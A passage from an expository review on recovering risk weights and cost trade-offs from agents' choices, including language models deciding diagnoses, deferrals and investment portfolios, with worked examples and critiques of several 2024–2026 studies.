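Kitaoka's loss is zero when some action that is optimal under the weights being tested matches or beats the agent's action on every feature. Suppose the clinic had wasted 2 hours every week, doing 4 hours of screening and 4 of calls. The suboptimality loss would again favour equal weights. Kitaoka's loss would accept any weights that favour screening, including the true ratio of 3, because they lead to 6 hours of screening and 4 of calls. It would reject weights that favour calls, because they lead to only 2 hours of screening, fewer than the clinic's 4. The method does not help with the scheduling error, because no available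 plan adds to either the 2 hours of screening or the 8 of calls without reducing the other.

In five experiments on synthetic and real data, Kitaoka paired the new loss and the suboptimality loss with the same optimisation methods. In 14 of 15 comparisons, the new loss was better at predicting actions that outperform the agent's. If some set of weights outperforms the agent in every case, the chance that the learned weights fail to do so in a new case falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. This guarantee applies only if the learned weights outperform the agent in all the observed cases, and the search can get stuck before it finds such weights.

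Weights chosen this way suit a system that should improve on the clinic, but they are not estimates of the clinic's priorities. Kitaoka proves that for one class of problems, which includes some whole-number problems, equal weights achieve a loss of zero whatever the agent did, so we would learn nothing about the agent from them.

An analyst who wants the agent's own weights can still use the comparison as a first check. If another available action was better on one feature and no worse on the rest, no set of positive weights makes the agent's choice optimal. The clinic's two unused hours may have been a mistake, or the analyst may have missed a constraint, such as a nurse who was off sick.

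## Risk weights recovered from language models

Language models are easier to test than drivers or doctors. A researcher can ask a model for its probabilities, show it the same case a hundred times, swap the order of the options, or train it to have a known weight and then try to recover that weight. Recent studies have done all of these and find that fitted weights often describe a model's choices well under one prompt, but can change substantially with small changes to the prompt.

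### Diagnosing patients or deferring

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, GPT-5 with minimal effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each had to judge whether patients had structural heart disease, diabetes or prediabetes, a fever (in children), or colic (in crying infants). The heart and diabetes cases came from public datasets, and the fever and colic cases came from probability models specified by clinicians. The researchers could therefore compute a reference probability of illness for each patient.

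In one query, the researchers described a patient and asked the language model for the probability of the condition. In a separate query, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a response that it could not make a decision as deferring. They then treated the reported probabilities as the language model's beliefs and used the softmax model to fit its penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral.

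Suppose the fitted penalties are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. A perfectly consistent model with these penalties diagnoses the illness when its probability is above 50%, rules it out below 12.5% and defers in between. If the penalty for deferral is only 0.1, the model diagnoses the illness above 90% and rules it out below 2.5%.

Under the plain prompt, some models deferred on almost every patient, so the fitted ratio of deferral cost to false-positive cost moved towards zero. As with the doctor who refers everyone, this ratio is better read as a bound than as a measurement. An answer of "can't decide" may also be a comment on the evidence rather than a choice of deferral as the lowest-cost option. The three-option fit doesn't use the forced answers when a model defers, so fitting them separately might show how even a model that always defers weighs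 false negatives against false positives.

### Stated costs and fitted costs

The researchers also asked each model to rate how bad the three outcomes are relative to one another, both for the condition in general and for each patient in a sample. They used each set of ratings and the model's reported probabilities to work out the best decision for every patient, then counted how often the model had made it.

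| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Fitted costs, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models' stated costs generally gave more weight to false negatives, relative to false positives, than their fitted costs did. However, the models were asked what the costs *should* be, not which costs they used. A doctor could sincerely believe that a missed illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm and still not practise that way. Similarly, a model may understand its own decisions but not follow the costs it endorses. Either way, a developer who relied on the stated costs would often mispredict what the model does.

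The averages make the fitted costs look more reliable than they are. For GPT-5 with minimal effort on the diabetes cases, the stated costs matched none of the decisions and the fitted costs matched 98.6%. If the model nearly always defers, a fitted deferral cost near zero can produce a match rate this high by predicting deferral for every patient. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often each model made its most common choice.

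In four of the 16 combinations of model and condition, at least one set of stated costs matched more decisions than the fitted costs. For Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, the costs stated for each patient matched 68.0% of decisions and the fitted costs matched 49.5%. This can happen because the costs were fitted by maximum likelihood, which, unlike Manski's method, does not maximize the number of decisions matched. In three of the four combinations, even the single general statement matched more decisions than the fitted costs, and Manski's method would have matched at least as many as that statement.

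In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes. The models also named the attribute that mattered most, which is simpler than giving a cost ratio. Safety was one of the attributes for drugs and policies, so its fitted weight is a kind of risk weight. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning.

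Researchers fitted one weight per attribute to each language model's choices on 400 problems, then used the weights to predict its choices on 100 new ones. Suppose the weights are 1 for safety and 1.5 for efficacy, and drug A is two levels safer but one level less effective than drug B. Safety contributes 2 in favour of A and efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of B, so the weights predict A, with safety as the main reason. Across all themes and settings, the fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute a model named as its main reason matched the one implied by the weights only 61.0% of the time.

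Part of that shortfall arises because Freedman and Toni define the main reason as the attribute that best supports the *predicted* choice. When the prediction is wrong, a model that names an attribute favouring its actual choice cannot match that reason. If models always named an attribute favouring their actual choice, every match would fall within the 80.4% of choices that the weights predicted correctly, and the agreement rate among those choices would be about 76%. The models' self-reports would then be imperfect but considerably better than they appear from the overall rate of 61%.

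Reasoning increased agreement between the attribute a model named and the one identified from its fitted weights for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in all three themes. For GPT-5-nano choosing between policies, agreement rose from 55% to 75%. Agreement fell in every theme for Ministral-3-14B, although its reasoning version was a different trained model. When the researchers replaced one drug attribute with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named it, and it was almost never the attribute identified from the fitted weights.

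### Predicting the effect of an instruction

A developer who dislikes a model's weights can state different ones in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues did this with several sets of costs and refitted the weights to the new decisions. They measured progress towards the stated weights on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. If the original ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost is 2 and the prompt specifies 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there.

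The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 with high effort was the most likely to land close to the target, meaning it moved between 80% and 120% of the required distance. GPT-5 with minimal effort was the most likely to fall short. Llama 4 Scout overshot most often, and DeepSeek-R1 moved in the wrong direction most often. The ratio of false negatives to false positives moved in the wrong direction more often than the deferral ratio did.

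The fitted weights also gave a forecast of how much each instruction would help. The calculation had three steps:

1. Simulate a perfectly consistent agent with the model's reported probabilities and original fitted costs, and add up its losses under the costs the developer wants.
2. Replace the fitted costs with the desired ones, simulate the decisions again, and record the percentage fall in the losses.
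3. Compare this predicted fall with the fall in the model's actual losses once the prompt states the desired costs.

The correlation between the predicted and actual falls was 0.56 across models, conditions and sets of costs, so the forecast accounts for about 31% of the variation in how much the instruction helped. The forecast is useful for deciding which models to correct first, but it is too weak to guarantee the result for any one of them.

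When the researchers replaced the desired costs in step 2 with the costs the model adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. The adopted costs come from decisions made after the instruction, so this figure is not a forecast. It does show that most of the first forecast's error came from models adopting the desired costs only partly, and comparatively little from behaviour that no set of costs could describe.

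### Supplying the probability

A prompt can also correct a model's beliefs by stating the patient's true probability of illness. If beliefs and risk weights are separate parts of a decision, this should change only the beliefs. Under that assumption, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was -0.26, so larger predicted gains tended to go with smaller actual ones. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers also used the weights fitted to the new decisions. Supplying a probability had changed the weights, and the models now acted as if deferring were worse than before.

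The models also became more consistent when the prompt included the true probability, with fitted costs matching between 90% and 99% of decisions. When the prompt instead gave GPT-5 with high effort the probability it had itself reported, fitted costs matched all of its decisions. A model can be this consistent by comparing the given probability with a fixed threshold, so the result reveals little about how it decides when given only a description of the patient.

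The examples in the prompts could also explain some of the shift. Each prompt ended with an example of the answer format, which read "Can decide: No" in the plain prompt and "Can decide: Yes" in the prompts that supplied probabilities or costs. Models often copy examples, so they may have deferred more under the plain prompt partly because its example deferred. The same difference could have made steering look more effective than it was, since a deferral ratio that starts near zero moves towards most targets as soon as the model becomes more decisive. Rerunning the experiment with identical examples would be an easy way to settle this.

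### Errors in the reported probabilities

The fitted costs depend on the probabilities that the models report, so Yamin and colleagues tested how sensitive the costs are to errors in those reports. They added random noise that changed the probabilities by about 10% on average. Under the plain prompt, the median cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. Replacing each report with the average of five answers changed them by less than 2%.

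They also asked for the probabilities with a set of costs in the prompt. Adding the costs changed the reported probabilities more than repeating the question did, especially for Llama 4 Scout. In the fits to decisions made under the same costs, the median change in the ratio of false-negative to false-positive cost was between 0.12 and 0.20 for three of the configurations and 0.59 for Llama.

These tests are reassuring about random errors, which tend to cancel out over many patients, but not about errors that all point the same way. If a model acts on probabilities twice as high as those it reports, its fitted costs will be wrong even if they explain its choices well, and adding noise to the reports would not reveal the mistake. Low sensitivity to noise is also unsurprising in a model that defers on nearly every patient, because its decisions barely depend on its probabilities.

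Another test checks whether a patient's true condition helps to predict the model's decision once the reported probability is known. If it does, the model used information that its report left out. For every configuration except Llama, reports from the plain question did better on this test than reports from the question that included costs, so the researchers used the plain reports. But a model that doubles every probability it reports could still pass, since the doubled probabilities carry the same information. Experiments that change the evidence about a patient by a known amount would be a stronger check on the scale of a model's beliefs.

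### Risk aversion in portfolio choices

The analyst can avoid the problem of hidden beliefs by putting all the risks in the question. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return varies. They assumed that a model values a portfolio at

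μ - b(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation and b is the risk weight. A positive b means that the model is averse to risk.

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B has 9% and 25%. B's expected return is 4 percentage points higher, and its bracketed term is 706 compared with 125 for A. A model is indifferent between them when its b is 4/(706 - 125), or about 0.0069. It chooses the safer portfolio if its b is higher and the riskier one if its b is lower.

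The researchers tested seven open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Ministral 3 8B and Qwen3 in two sizes. For these models, they read the scores, called logits, for the labels A and B just before the answer. Softmax converts the scores into choice probabilities, so a single run replaces many repeated choices. They fitted the other risk weights to sampled answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

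All 12 models were risk-averse under the main prompt. The estimates of b ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, so these two would choose differently in the example. Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk whenever one was available. Their preferences rarely formed cycles. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score on the test for cycles, at 86%, and most of the others scored above 95%.

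The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores on pairs that the researchers had selected to make b easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on randomly drawn pairs. The estimates of b were similar in both cases, which suggests that b is a fair summary of how these models trade return against risk, though it leaves out much of the detail.

### Recovering a weight that researchers installed

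Nobody knows a language model's true risk weight, so a good fit cannot show that an estimate is right. Buchanan and Foster therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow their formula with a value of b they had chosen, then estimated b from its answers on new pairs of portfolios. This is the test with simulated agents and known weights, run on a real language model.

The estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, an error of 13%, and 0.004560 for a target of 0.0045, an error of 1.3%. Buchanan and Foster say that both targets lie inside the 95% confidence intervals, but each target is more than three of their reported standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) from its estimate. The estimates are close enough for most purposes, although the intervals are too narrow.

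The experiment confirms that the estimator works on a model that follows the formula, but it cannot show that untrained models follow it. A good estimate of b also does not guarantee consistent behaviour elsewhere. An earlier version of the training produced estimates that matched both targets to four decimal places, yet adding a clearly inferior third portfolio changed the trained models' odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Extra training against this fault reduced it in the final version.

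Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the reward used to train a model. They trained two small models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a reward that scored non-toxic text from each trained model higher than toxic text from the original. The fitted rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. New models trained on these rewards performed as well as or better than the originals on toxicity tests.

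This is weaker evidence of recovery than it appears, because the researchers sorted the examples by toxicity before fitting anything. That comparison could produce a reward that separates toxic from non-toxic text even if the model had instead learned to be brief or cheerful. Accuracy is also the wrong measure of success, because a perfect reconstruction would make the same mistakes as the true reward, and the fitted rewards classified text slightly better than the true reward did. A fairer test would compare unsorted text from the two models and score the fitted reward by its agreement with the true reward.

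The fitted reward is also a weighted sum of the model's internal features, few of which a person could name. It can rank two pieces of text but does not give an exchange rate between toxicity and another concern, such as usefulness. The portfolio formula is much cruder, but its single weight is far easier to interpret.

### Wording and option order

Buchanan and Foster repeated their estimates for the open-weight models with two other wordings of the same choice. One presented the portfolios compactly, almost as a table, and the other used slightly different sentences. For four models they also tried a prompt that asked the model to reason before answering. The table gives the estimates of b.

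| Model | Main wording | Compact | Reworded sentences | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
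| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |

The dividing line between the two portfolios in the example is a weight of 0.0069. The fitted weights of three of the seven models imply the safer choice under the main wording and the riskier one under both alternatives. Llama 3.1 8B went from one of the most risk-averse models to one barely distinguishable from risk-neutral. The standard deviation of its estimates across the three wordings is about 0.0045, more than ten times the standard error of its first estimate, 0.0004. An interval computed from one wording therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty about how this model treats risk.

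The order of the options matters too. When both portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one label over the other. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by showing every pair in both orders. Suppose a model scores portfolio P 0.5 higher than Q on merit, and whichever portfolio comes first gets a bonus of 1.4. P leads by 1.9 when it comes first and trails by 0.9 when it comes second. Averaging 1.9 and -0.9 removes the bonus and gives the correct difference of 0.5.

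The correction recovers the weight but does not change the behaviour, so a user who shows this model the pair once will get whichever portfolio comes first. In the open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when return had to be traded against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were about equally attractive according to the fitted formula. These close choices also reveal the most about a risk weight.

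Adding a third portfolio that is worse than the other two should not change the odds between those two. The average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15 for Gemma 4 and about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's change is smaller mainly because its choices respond weakly to everything. With the risk term held fixed, one more point of expected return multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by 4.4 for Gemma and only 1.04 for Llama. Measured in points of return, the third portfolio shifted Llama's preference more than Gemma's, by roughly 4.2 compared with 1.8.

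### Whether the weights describe stable preferences

Most of these choices were hypothetical. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) instead asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study measured preferences between tasks rather than risk weights, but it fitted them with a softmax model of paired choices and included some features related to harm.

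In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. A high risk that the answer would cause harm roughly halved the odds that a model would choose a question. If the person asking would probably not welcome an honest answer, the odds fell by a factor of about six. These results don't show that the models give more weight to avoiding unwelcome answers than to avoiding harm, because the researchers had screened the real questions for harmfulness beforehand. The comparison also depends on how the models labelled the questions, and they often disagreed.

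More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of -0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Some of the cycles in weaker models came from favouring the option in one position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to -0.60. With the same exclusion, the correlation for a second set of choices, between professional tasks, was -0.25 and not statistically significant.

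Models that reason before answering were less affected by position. On the professional tasks, position changed their odds by a factor of about 1.8 on average, compared with 11 for the other models. When Buchanan and Foster prompted four small models to explain their reasoning, position bias instead grew in all four and reversed direction in one. Training a model to reason may have a different effect from asking it to, although the reasoning models in the larger study were also more capable in general.

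Three findings within a single setting support the view that models have stable preferences. The fitted weights predict new choices well above chance, models almost never choose an option that is worse in every respect, and a model's initial weights partly predict how an instruction will affect it. Random answers would show none of these patterns. Some models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B, also kept similar risk weights under every wording tested.

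Some changes in the weights are consistent with this view. A model told that missed illnesses are very harmful should change its weights, just as a nurse may refer fewer patients when the hospital is full. Changes in the weights are evidence against the view when they follow a change to the prompt that gives no reason to weigh mistakes differently, such as a new sentence structure, a swapped order or an inferior third option. Adding a stated probability is another such change, because it is a reason to revise a belief but doesn't affect how harmful a mistake would be. By this standard, the weights of Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B describe the model together with its prompt, and an estimate made with one prompt is a poor guide to the weights under another.

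A developer who wants a risk weight for a deployed model should therefore estimate it with the prompt used in deployment, show the options in every order, and repeat the estimate with many equivalent wordings. The bootstrap can then resample wordings as well as cases. Three wordings are enough to reveal a problem but too few to give a reliable interval.

Researchers need to estimate risk weights separately for the newest models. Wang and colleagues tested the most capable models in this group of studies but did not fit risk weights to them. The fitted costs and risk weights come mainly from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and older or smaller systems. If the trend in consistency continues, a single set of weights should describe later models' choices better, but the trend does not show whether those weights will be more or less cautious.
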